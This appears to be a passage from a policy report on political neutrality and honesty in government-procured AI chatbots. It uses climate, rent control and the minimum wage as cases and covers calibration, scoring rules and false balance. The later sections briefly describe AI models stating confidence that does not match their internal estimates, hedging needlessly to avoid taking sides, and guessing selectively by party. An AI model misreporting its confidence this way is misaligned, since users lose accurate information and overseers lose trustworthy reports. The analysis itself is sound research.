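The evidence overwhelmingly favors human activity as the main cause of recent warming. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming since 1850–1900 at 1.37 °C in 2025, rising by about 0.27 °C per decade. Averaged over 2016–2025, total warming was 1.26 °C, of which humans caused 1.24 °C, so natural causes explain almost none of it. The National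 Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) calls the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute", though it notes some remaining uncertainties. For example, scientists are much less sure how far temperatures would rise if carbon dioxide doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

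In the United States, the conclusion that climate change is mostly caused by human activity is associated with the left. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* cites 2015 Pew findings that 87% of scientists but 50% of the public held this view. Pew also found that 71% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans held it, including people who leaned towards each party. The government that buys the models has taken a side on a closely related question. CBS News' *National Academies publishes strongest rebuke yet of the EPA* reports that in July 2025 the Trump administration began to revoke a 2009 Environmental Protection Agency finding that six greenhouse gases threaten public health.

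The evidence also strongly supports a conclusion associated with the political right, that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) studied a 1994 vote in San Francisco that extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. They compared buildings from just before and just after that cutoff. Landlords of the newly controlled buildings cut the supply of rental housing in them by 15%, often by converting apartments for sale, which they estimated raised rents across the city by about 5%. Tenants who already lived in controlled buildings benefited and were more likely to stay in their homes. When the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists in 2012 whether such laws had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing, 81% disagreed and 2% agreed.

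The evidence on new construction is weaker. Kholodilin (2024) reviewed 112 empirical studies of rent control, and roughly two-thirds of those that covered construction found that it fell. Many rent laws exempt new buildings, which may explain why the rest did not. The claim "rent control reduces the supply of rental housing" in a model's answer is therefore better supported than the claim "rent control stops people building".

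Economists have not settled whether moderate minimum-wage rises, say to no more than 60% of the local median wage, reduce employment. Card and Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05, and found no loss of jobs. Cengiz and colleagues (2019) examined 138 state-level increases and found little change in the number of low-wage jobs over the following five years. But Neumark and Shirley (2022) found that the preferred estimate in 79% of American studies since the early 1990s showed a negative effect on employment. Dube and Zipperer (2024) put the median estimate from 72 studies at −0.13, meaning that a policy that raises affected workers' pay by 10% reduces their employment by about 1.3%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the loss is small or zero. In 2013, 34%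 of the Chicago panel agreed that a $9 federal minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain.

According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher of education Emily Robertson distinguishes disagreements between experts and the public from disagreements solely among experts. Global warming is clearly a disagreement of the first kind, and rent control mostly is. The minimum wage divides experts as well as the public.

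### When a matter counts as controversial

Robertson's field has argued about controversy for decades because teachers face much the same choice as developers. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017), following Michael Hand, describes teaching a claim directively as intending to persuade pupils that it is true or false. A teacher can do this or explain the positions and let pupils decide, just as a language model can give an answer or survey opinion.

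Under the behavioural criterion, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971, an issue is controversial if people disagree about it. This is easy to apply and leaves officials little room to impose their own views, but it makes nearly everything controversial. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, objects that it would make the Holocaust controversial because a small number of people deny it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, cites an actual case from 2014 in which California eighth graders had to examine whether the Holocaust happened.

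Requiring a larger number of dissenters would keep out Holocaust denial, but then whether a claim counts as disputed would depend on its popularity. Journell reports that about 30% of Americans in 2016 believed that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Teachers he trains readily call the shape of the Earth settled but hesitate over this claim, because many of their pupils and pupils' parents believe it. He also cites research in which Republicans who knew more about politics were more likely to make the claim, and suspects that many of them knew they had no evidence. Kahan (2015), in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, similarly argues that survey questions about "belief in" evolution or global warming measure who people are rather than what they know. If so, the behavioural criterion counts some declarations of loyalty as disagreements about fact.

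Robert Dearden's epistemic criterion (1981) is stricter, counting a matter as controversial only if "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to reason". *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) sets out Hand's 2008 argument for this criterion. Hand argues that education aims at rational thought, so teachers should encourage pupils to accept a claim if and only if the evidence for it is adequate. They should therefore leave open only questions on which the evidence permits more than one answer. Hand adds that if teachers stay neutral whenever people disagree, pupils learn that consensus rather than evidence justifies belief.

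The main objection to the epistemic criterion is that people also disagree about what is reasonable. Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge, standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far. A question can therefore be settled, as several about the far side of the moon were. But he conceded that serious people may disagree about whether a question has been settled, and wondered whether a vote or a panel of experts could decide. Bertucio thinks that in practice the majority of educators, or the loudest, would decide, so the epistemic criterion would reduce to the behavioural one.

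This is a serious problem for moral questions, which are Bertucio's main concern. He allows that Dearden's approach raises fewer problems for scientific questions, and researchers do share methods for measuring temperatures or counting rental units. Anders and Shudak would also test whether the authoritative experts in the relevant fields agree, although someone then has to decide who the experts are. Tillson rejects Hand's two main arguments but keeps the criterion for claims where a false belief does serious harm. That would cover much of what people ask a government chatbot about health or benefits. Hand surveys the objections in *Revisited* (2026) and still defends his position.

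Under the political criterion, teachers should teach an answer to a moral question if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, imply one. Otherwise, the question is controversial. Hand objected that this confuses advice with coercion. As Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026) explains, the state should not force people to eat well, but a school may still recommend healthy eating. Anders and Shudak add that public values change, so the criterion would once have required teachers to condemn divorce and would now require them to accept it. A more basic defect is that the criterion cannot settle contested empirical questions, because no commitment to liberty or equality implies anything about how many apartments landlords will withdraw from the market.

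Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy proposed a variant, the politically authentic criterion, under which an issue is open if it has traction on ballots, in courts or in legislatures. Jordan (2021), in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, illustrates the difficulty with climate change, which is "empirically settled, but politically open". Even Hess and McAvoy do not want teachers to treat a settled empirical issue as open, because students would then have to take seriously evidence that is known to be false.

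| Criterion | Human-caused warming | Rent control and rental supply | Minimum wage and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Open | Open | Open |
| Epistemic | Settled | Largely settled | Open |
| Political | Public values imply no answer | Public values imply no answer | Public values imply no answer |
| Politically authentic | Open | Open | Open |

Suppose an agency requires its chatbot to survey the positions on every controversial question without endorsing one. If the agency uses the behavioural or politically authentic criterion to decide which questions are controversial, the chatbot has to present human-caused warming as an open question, which it cannot do honestly. The same happens under the political criterion if the agency treats a factual question as open because public values don't settle it. Under the epistemic criterion, the chatbot has to be even-handed only where the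 evidence leaves room for it, so it can be both neutral and honest.

Ordinary bias tests may not show which criterion a model follows in practice. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) note in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that a model can do well on a political compass test, which maps its opinions by ideology, and still present false balance on settled questions.

People also don't apply one criterion consistently. In *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy*, Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau (2026) asked 23 German teacher educators, in five groups, which views on addressing climate change belong in a classroom discussion. The participants gave many kinds of reasons, which varied with the context. Contracting officers with no definition of "neutral" will probably also use different criteria in different contexts.

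### Taking a carbon tax apart

People's views on whether to adopt a carbon tax depend on what they expect it to do as well as on their values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which limits its study of neutrality to values-driven questions, uses carbon taxes as an example of such a question, in contrast to whether climate change is occurring.

Suppose a user asks an agency's chatbot whether the United States should tax carbon dioxide at $40 a ton. The model first has to specify the proposal, for example by assuming that the tax covers all fossil fuels and that the government decides separately how to use the revenue. It can then list the factual claims that supporters and opponents rely on, with a probability for each. The probabilities below are rough illustrations, not published estimates.

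| Factual claim | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing most of the current warming | Over 99% | The temperature record and the pattern of warming |
| The tax would cut US emissions by at least 3% within a few years | 90% | A 2024 review of 21 carbon-pricing schemes, at least 17 of which cut emissions, mostly by 5–21% |
| By itself, the tax would lower global temperature in 2050 by less than 0.02 °C | 95% | The calculation below |
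| Before any rebate, poorer households would lose a larger share of their income | 75% | They spend more of it on energy, but some benefits rise with prices |
| The tax would reduce total US employment by more than 1% | 10% | Studies of European carbon taxes, most of which found little effect |

The temperature figure is simple to calculate. The United States emits about 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, so a 10% cut would avoid 0.5 billion tons a year, or 12.5 billion over 25 years. The IPCC's best estimate is that every trillion tons warms the planet by 0.45 °C, so the cut would avoid about 0.006 °C of warming. Even a 20% cut, with a high estimate of warming per ton, would avoid less than 0.02 °C. Opponents of the tax would cite this result. Supporters would reply that an American tax could lead other countries to act or make clean technology cheaper. That is also a factual claim,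 but its probability is much harder to estimate.

The model then lists the value questions, without answering them:

- How much should people today give up for people who will live in 2100?
- Should the US government count harm to foreigners as much as harm to Americans?
- Is it fair for rural drivers to pay more than people who can take a train?
- Should governments use taxes to change how people behave?

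Finally, it can show how judgments of fact and value combine, so that two people who accept every row of the table can still disagree about the tax. Someone who gives full weight to foreigners and future generations, and expects other countries to follow, will probably support the tax, while someone who thinks a government owes most to its present citizens, and expects no one to follow, will probably oppose it.

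### Where values get back in

A model that answers in this way still has to choose its words. "Carbon pollution" and "carbon dioxide emissions" can refer to the same gas, but the first phrase implies that someone is doing wrong. Chalmers's test helps because a model can usually find a plainer substitute, but it cannot avoid evaluative words entirely. Even the National Academies' conclusion refers to "harm" and "welfare", though few people would object to calling more deaths from heat a harm.

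Choosing which facts to mention is harder to make neutral. A reply about the carbon tax could truthfully include only the cut in emissions or only the 0.006 °C, but the two replies would leave readers with opposite impressions. No observation shows which facts belong in a short answer. A developer could tell the model to include any well-supported fact that would matter to a reasonable person on either side, but if there are twenty such facts and room for five, the model still has to judge which are most important.

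Some measures have values built into them. The social cost of carbon is the estimated dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Most of that damage lies far in the future, so economists apply a discount rate, which reduces its value for each year of delay. At 2% a year, $1,000 of damage 75 years from now counts as about $226 today, while at 7% it counts as about $6. The choice of rate depends partly on facts about interest rates and economic growth, and partly on a judgment about how much future people matter.

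In 2023 the EPA estimated the social cost of carbon at $190 a ton, counting damage worldwide and using a central discount rate of 2%. President Trump's first administration had estimated it at between about $1 and $7, counting only damage within the United States and using discount rates of 3% and 7%. A carbon tax of $40 a ton looks too low by the first estimate and far too high by the second. An AI model that presented either estimate as "the" social cost of carbon would be taking a side.

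The economic cases raise the same problem on a smaller scale. When a San Francisco landlord sells an apartment to someone who moves in, the city loses a rental but not a home, and whether that counts as a loss of "housing supply" depends on what one cares about. An employer can respond to a higher minimum wage by cutting hours rather than jobs, so an analyst who counts only jobs may miss some of the lost work.

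### Whether partial separation is enough

Some philosophers think such examples show that nobody can fully separate facts from values. Hilary Putnam, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), pointed to words such as "cruel", which describe and condemn at once. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

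Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do, as the model does in the carbon tax example. But scientists also make judgments before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas (2000) described pathologists who counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study. Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline cases, and someone more worried about missing a cancer risk would have reason to count more of them as tumours.

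This seems right, but a procurement rule doesn't need a perfect separation. A tester can recalculate an answer under assumptions that reflect each side's values, and if it hardly changes, the model can treat the question as factual. Human-caused warming passes this test easily, because views about future generations don't change the temperature record. The 15% fall in San Francisco's controlled rentals also passes, provided the model says "rentals" and not "homes". The social cost of carbon fails, because it ranges from $1 to $190 depending on the assumptions.

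When an estimate depends on a value judgment, the model can state the assumption along with the number. For example, it can say that the social cost of carbon is $190 a ton if damage is counted worldwide and discounted at 2%. The executive order's exception for judgments that users can readily see should then apply.

Neither remedy helps much when the whole disagreement is about whether a word applies. If a user asks whether a fetus is a person, a model can describe fetal development week by week. People on both sides may accept every sentence of that description, but few of them would consider it an answer.

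## What honesty requires when the evidence is lopsided

A model that has separated the facts in a dispute from the values still has to indicate its confidence in the facts. The executive order calls for truthful answers, but a reply can contain nothing false and still mislead users about where the evidence points, so users also need honesty and calibration.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

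*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls an AI system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A tester checks truthfulness by comparing the model's statements with the world, and honesty by comparing them with the model's own beliefs. A model trained on faulty budget figures may be honest but wrong when it reports that a tax cut paid for itself. A model that tells all users what they hope to hear is not honest, even though it will sometimes be right.

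Evans and colleagues thought standards should target truthfulness before honesty. They doubted that anyone could reliably read a model's beliefs, and a developer with something to hide could make those beliefs especially hard to read. Training might also reward a model for believing convenient falsehoods, which it could then state honestly.

Their definition of truthfulness is deliberately narrow. A model that never says anything satisfies it, and so does one that misleads people using only true statements. They put calibration, clarity and not misleading people on a longer list of desirable qualities, which they considered too vague for a precise standard. But that list matters more on lopsided questions, because it covers false balance. An honest answer to such a question has to give the model's best assessment, with the confidence it warrants.

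Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. Let c be the probability a model states for a claim, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The model is calibrated if, for every value v that it uses,

P(y = 1 | c = v) = v.

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true, and the same holds at every other level. Nobody can judge calibration from a single reply, because a claim given 80% can still be false.

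A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days in a city, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but doesn't tell people whether rain is more likely today than on any other day. Suppose 60% of the claims in a political test are true. A model that assigns each claim a 60% chance of being true is calibrated on the test, even though it treats human-caused warming and the effect of minimum wages as equally uncertain. Honesty also requires the model to use the evidence it has.

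### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they really hold. Two proper rules are in wide use:

- **Logarithmic:** the penalty is −ln c if the claim is true and −ln(1 − c) if it is false.
- **Brier,** named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier: the penalty is (c − y)².

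Some natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast c and the outcome y, and the forecaster's real probability were 0.6. The expected penalty would be 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c, or 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain.

The Brier rule avoids this because of the square. If the real probability is q, the expected penalty is

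q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the claim is. The second term is the cost of stating something other than q, and it is zero only when c = q. Under the logarithmic rule, the corresponding cost is

q ln(q/c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c)),

which is also zero only when c = q. Its unit is the nat.

These formulas measure the loss from forced balance on a single claim. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a probability of 0.97, but a neutrality rule makes the model treat it as 0.5.

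| Probability the evidence supports | Probability the model states | Extra logarithmic penalty (nats) | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

A loss of 0.56 nats means that an honest model typically gives the correct answer 1.75 times as much probability as a model forced to treat both sides as equally likely. Over ten such independent claims, the factor grows to about 270. When the evidence supports a probability of only 0.6, the factor over ten claims is about 1.2. Forced balance therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on a question like the minimum wage, where the evidence is fairly even, but greatly on a question like human-caused warming.

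The difference matters to people who act on the answer. Suppose a city can spend $55 million now to replace rental housing it might lose under a new rent law, or pay $100 million later if the supply falls. An official whose chatbot puts the risk at 50% expects waiting to cost $50 million, and so waits. If the evidence supports 97%, the expected cost of waiting is $97 million, which is $42 million more than acting now. If it supports 60%, waiting costs only $5 million more on average.

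The last row of the table shows the opposite fault, false certainty. Proper scoring rules also penalise overstating a 60% case heavily, so they don't favour blunt models over cautious ones. The logarithmic rule penalises false certainty about a 60% claim more than false balance about a 97% claim, while the Brier rule does the reverse. A tester who is particularly worried about confident mistakes would choose the logarithmic rule, because its penalty has no upper limit.

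### Why equal agreement fails on a set of claims

An official might accept all this for single claims but still want a model's agreement to even out over many. Suppose a tester collects side-coded claims, which are factual claims that one political side tends to assert and the other to deny. The tester then requires the model's average confidence in side A's claims to equal its average confidence in side B's. A model that is calibrated on each side's claims can meet this requirement only if both sides are right equally often. The proof is short:

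1. Take side A's claims and sort them into piles by the confidence the model states. If a pile at confidence v has n claims, the total confidence in the pile is v × n.
2. Because the model is calibrated on side A's claims, v × n of the claims in that pile are true. The total confidence in each pile therefore equals the number of true claims in it.
3. Adding up the piles, the total confidence in side A's claims equals the number of them that are true. Dividing by the number of claims, the average confidence equals the share that is true.
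4. The same holds for side B, so the two averages are equal only if the two shares are equal.

The proof requires the model to be calibrated on each side's claims separately. A model could be calibrated overall and still favour side A. For example, among the claims to which it gives 80%, 70% of side A's might be true and 90% of side B's. The errors cancel out, but the model overestimates side A's claims and underestimates side B's. Calibration within each side rules this out, so it is itself a kind of neutral treatment.

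If a model can only agree or disagree with claims, requiring it to agree equally often with both sides forces it to make errors when one side has more true claims. Suppose each side makes 100 claims, of which 70 of side A's and 50 of side B's are true. If the model must agree with 60 from each side, it has to reject at least 10 of side A's true claims and accept at least 10 of side B's false ones, making at least 20 errors. No other equal number produces fewer errors. With 50 agreements each, the model rejects at least 20 true claims from side A, and with 70 each, it accepts at least 20 false claims from side B. Changing the target between 50 and 70 changes which errors the model must make, but the minimum number remains 20, the difference between the two sides' numbers of true claims.

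A model that states probabilities can spread the error across all the claims. It could lower its confidence in every claim from side A by 10 percentage points and raise it in every claim from side B by the same amount, for a Brier penalty of only 0.01 per claim. Equal agreement is therefore always miscalibrated when the two sides' claims are true at different rates, but the miscalibration can be mild if the gap is small. The penalty grows with the square of the shift. If 90% of side A's claims and 30% of side B's were true, the shift would be 30 points and the penalty 0.09 per claim. Some claims couldn't be shifted that far, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

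### The same conflict in courts and on social media

Fairness researchers proved similar results about people a few years earlier. American courts used a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants were to be arrested again. In 2016, ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

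*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that a tool generally cannot satisfy both sides of that argument. The paper considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who are rearrested, and the same average score in both groups for people who are not. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same rate of rearrest.

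To see why, let r be a group's rearrest rate, x the average score of its members who are not rearrested, and y the average score of those who are. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal r, so

(1 − r)x + ry = r.

If x and y are the same for both groups but r differs, this gives two lines that cross only at x = 0 and y = 1. At that point, the tool gives everyone a score of exactly 0 or 1 and is always right. Kleinberg and colleagues also noted that a calibrated tool can't give the two groups the same average score when their rates differ, which is the equal-agreement result applied to defendants instead of claims.

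The theorem also rules out a more modest definition of neutrality, which requires equal average confidence in the two sides' true claims, and in their false claims, rather than equal agreement with each side. For the earlier sides with 70 and 50 true claims, a calibrated model might give 90% confidence to 75 of side A's claims and 50 of side B's, and 10% to all the others. Its average confidence in false claims would be 30% for side A and 18% for side B. Side B could complain that the model is more credulous about side A's false claims, although the model applies the same standard to every claim.

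Alexandra Chouldechova proved a version for yes-or-no predictions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Applied to claims, it means that if a model's endorsements are equally reliable for both sides, and one side is right more often, the model must reject a larger share of one side's true claims, accept a larger share of the other's false ones, or both.

The analogy is limited because a claim about rental housing, unlike a defendant, can't be harmed by unfair treatment. A wrong score can keep a defendant in jail, so there are moral reasons to care about how errors fall on groups of people, perhaps even if that makes the scores somewhat less accurate. People who believe a claim about rental housing do have an interest in a fair hearing, which is a reason to examine their evidence properly but not to report a different result.

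*Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were later about 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But they had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, rated the sites. A politically neutral rule against sharing low-quality news would therefore still have suspended more pro-Trump users. This makes unequal suspensions poor evidence of bias, though the study doesn't show that Twitter's actual rules were neutral.

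### Who picks the claims

A critic could accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers 70 and 50, because there is no official list of political claims to sample from. A tester who asks mostly about climate science will find one side right more often, while one who asks mostly about rent control may find the reverse. "Side A is right 70% of the time" would then describe the tester's list, and we could learn little about the model or the two sides from how the model leans on that list.

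This is the best reply to the argument, and there is evidence for it. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score replies during post-training. They trained the models on true and false statements, after removing most political content, and then used them to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. In 11 of 12 cases the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. But the lean varied by topic. The models favoured the left on climate, energy and labour unions, and the right on taxes. A tester who had asked only about taxes would have reported a right-leaning model. Many of the statements are opinions rather than factual claims, so the scores can't show which side is right more often.

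The critic is right that one arbitrary list can't reveal a bias or a party's general reliability. But equal agreement still fails as a requirement. The proof holds for every list, so a model required to agree equally with both sides will be miscalibrated whenever their shares of true claims differ, whoever wrote the list. In use, users pick the claims by asking about whatever is in the news, and no developer can promise that their questions will contain equal shares of true claims from each side. The critic's objection is a reason to choose test claims carefully, for example so that each side is right equally often.

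### Confidence in words

Models more often write "likely" than "0.7", which makes their confidence harder to score. Even official scales define the word differently. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for probabilities of 55–80%, while the IPCC uses it for 66% and above. An intelligence analyst would therefore call a claim with a 60% probability "likely", but the IPCC could call it "about as likely as not".

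Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they took the probability terms to be less extreme than the scientists intended. Many read "very likely", which the IPCC uses for at least 90%, as a much lower probability. A model that correctly uses the phrase for a 97% claim may therefore leave readers too doubtful. Giving a number next to the phrase removes most of the ambiguity.

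Saying "experts agree" can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. If 80% of economists think a claim is slightly more likely than not to be true, "most economists agree" is accurate, but the evidence might justify only 60% confidence in the claim. A model can avoid overstating the evidence by giving the split among experts, where someone has measured it, and separately saying how strong the evidence is.

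A proper score for a reply in words would therefore depend on the probability that readers take away from it. A tester can have a group of readers, or another model standing in for them, read the reply and estimate how likely the claim is. This test catches false balance that a sentence-by-sentence fact check would miss. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on making models dependable, describes a training method based on a similar principle, in which developers simulate a listener who accepts or rejects the model's answers.

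### Real and invented uncertainty

An honest model often has to acknowledge uncertainty, as the order itself requires. It is hard to distinguish real uncertainty from uncertainty that a model adds to avoid taking a side.

Evans and colleagues proposed penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. One of their examples, a question that evaluators cannot settle, is whether a high minimum wage reduces employment. A flat statement that it doesn't would break the rule, but the same view with suitable caveats would not. They would even allow a model to suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees, because they wanted to leave room for unpopular views that might turn out to be right.

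Under such a standard, lower confidence always makes a penalty less likely. A developer could therefore satisfy it by hedging on everything, including human-caused warming. Evans and colleagues expected irritated users to discourage developers from adding needless caveats, but an agency that fears political complaints may prefer those caveats. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to hedge needlessly because it also penalises a model for being less sure than the evidence warrants.

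People use "uncertainty" to mean both how likely a claim is to be true and how easily new evidence could change that estimate. A claim might stand at 60% after hundreds of good studies or after one small study. In the first case the model can be confident in that number, and in the second it should warn the reader that new evidence could easily change it. An estimate of 60% is honest in both cases, but a good answer makes clear which one applies.

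Uncertainty usually concerns a specific question. Scientists are unsure how far a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and a model's answer can include that uncertainty. But using it to suggest that humans may not be causing the warming would be misleading. It would also be misleading to cite the mixed studies of rent control and new construction to cast doubt on the finding about existing rentals.

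Another sign is whether the hedging varies with the strength of the evidence. If a model uses the same "views differ" paragraph for a 97% claim and a 60% claim, readers can't learn from it how well supported either one is. A user can also ask the model whether they would significantly change their mind after researching the topic for a day, a follow-up question that Evans and colleagues suggested. If the model has just presented a lopsided question as a toss-up, its answer must be either "probably yes" or false.

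### How well current models express uncertainty

All this assumes that a model's stated confidence reflects its evidence, but it often doesn't. When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes some small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were correct.

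Models often contain better information than they report. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) examined the numbers inside models as the models answered questions. One pattern in those numbers gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer was correct. Another corresponded to the confidence the model stated, and the two patterns were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). When Miao and Ungar adjusted the models so that their stated confidence matched the internal estimate, calibration improved in every model tested.

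This makes the gap partly a failure of honesty, meaning that what the model says doesn't match what its own computations support. It also weakens the objection that nobody can check honesty, although a method that works on questions with known answers may not work as well on politically contested ones.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models beat the human tester, but the comparison is limited because there was only one. Several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and accurately states its chance of being right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally produced better scores, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

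The most closely watched figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and lets a model decline to answer. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that a model gives a wrong answer half the time when it fails to give the right one, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

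The leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

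A model with a low hallucination rate may also know less. On the previous version of the benchmark, whose scores can't be compared with these, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported nearly equal overall scores for two very different models. The shares of wrong and other responses below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Response | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
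|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63% | 50% |
| Wrong | About 19% | About 8% |
| Partly correct or declined | About 18% | About 42% |
| Overall score (correct minus wrong) | 43 | 42 |

But developers can make a model guess less without reducing its knowledge. On the same older version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

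Answering raises a model's expected overall score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, because a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses. It therefore makes sense for a model to answer when that chance is 55%, but whether the answer is honest depends on whether the model tells the user about the 55%, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure. Artificial Analysis breaks results down by subject, such as law or health, but not by political side. A model could guess freely on claims that suit one party, decline to answer on claims that suit the other, and still have the same hallucination rate as a model that treated both alike.

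## Neutrality as equal space or equal approval

A model that must agree equally often with each side's factual claims will be miscalibrated whenever one side is right more often. People who want neutrality of outcome usually check whether an answer includes both sides, give the model a political quiz, or ask readers what they think of its replies, and rarely ask for equal agreement itself. Most headlines about left-leaning chatbots come from these measures, and a contracting officer looking for a way to score "neutral" will probably find them first.

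Four versions are in use:

- **Equal space:** every answer on a political topic includes an argument for each side. In the strict form, each side gets the same number of words.
- **Midpoint score:** the model's score on a political quiz is zero, where left-wing answers count as negative and right-wing answers as positive.
- **No perceived slant:** readers rate each answer from −1 (favours the left) to +1 (favours the right), and the average is zero.
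- **Equal approval:** people on opposing sides of an issue approve of the answer to the same degree.

None of these definitions refers to evidence. This omission hardly matters for whether abortion should be legal, but it matters a lot for a question like whether humans are warming the planet.

### Equal space and false balance

American newspapers followed something like the strict rule for years. For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff read 636 articles on global warming that four leading papers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution. The habit has since become less common. In *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (2021), McAllister and colleagues judged 90% of 4,856 newspaper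 articles from 2005 to 2019 to be accurate about the human role.

Derek Koehler tested how false balance affects readers in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). He showed people how many members of an expert panel took each side of a question, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less than those who saw only the counts did, and they were worse at distinguishing questions with a strong consensus from questions without one. They had seen the exact counts, so a model can't fully undo false balance by including how many experts take each side. Imundo and Rapp found in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022) that a plain statement of where the weight of evidence lies reduces the effect.

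Giving each side equal space suits the question of whether moderate minimum wage rises cost jobs, since economists are divided on it. On rent control and global warming, it would give half of each answer to a view that few experts hold.

A rule that only requires the model to mention both sides is much less harmful, because it still allows an accurate account of the evidence. For example, the model could answer, "Rent control usually reduces the supply of rental housing. In San Francisco, landlords cut rental housing in newly controlled buildings by 15%, though existing tenants benefited and were more likely to stay." This 32-word answer gives each side of the policy debate a point without suggesting that the evidence on supply is evenly split.

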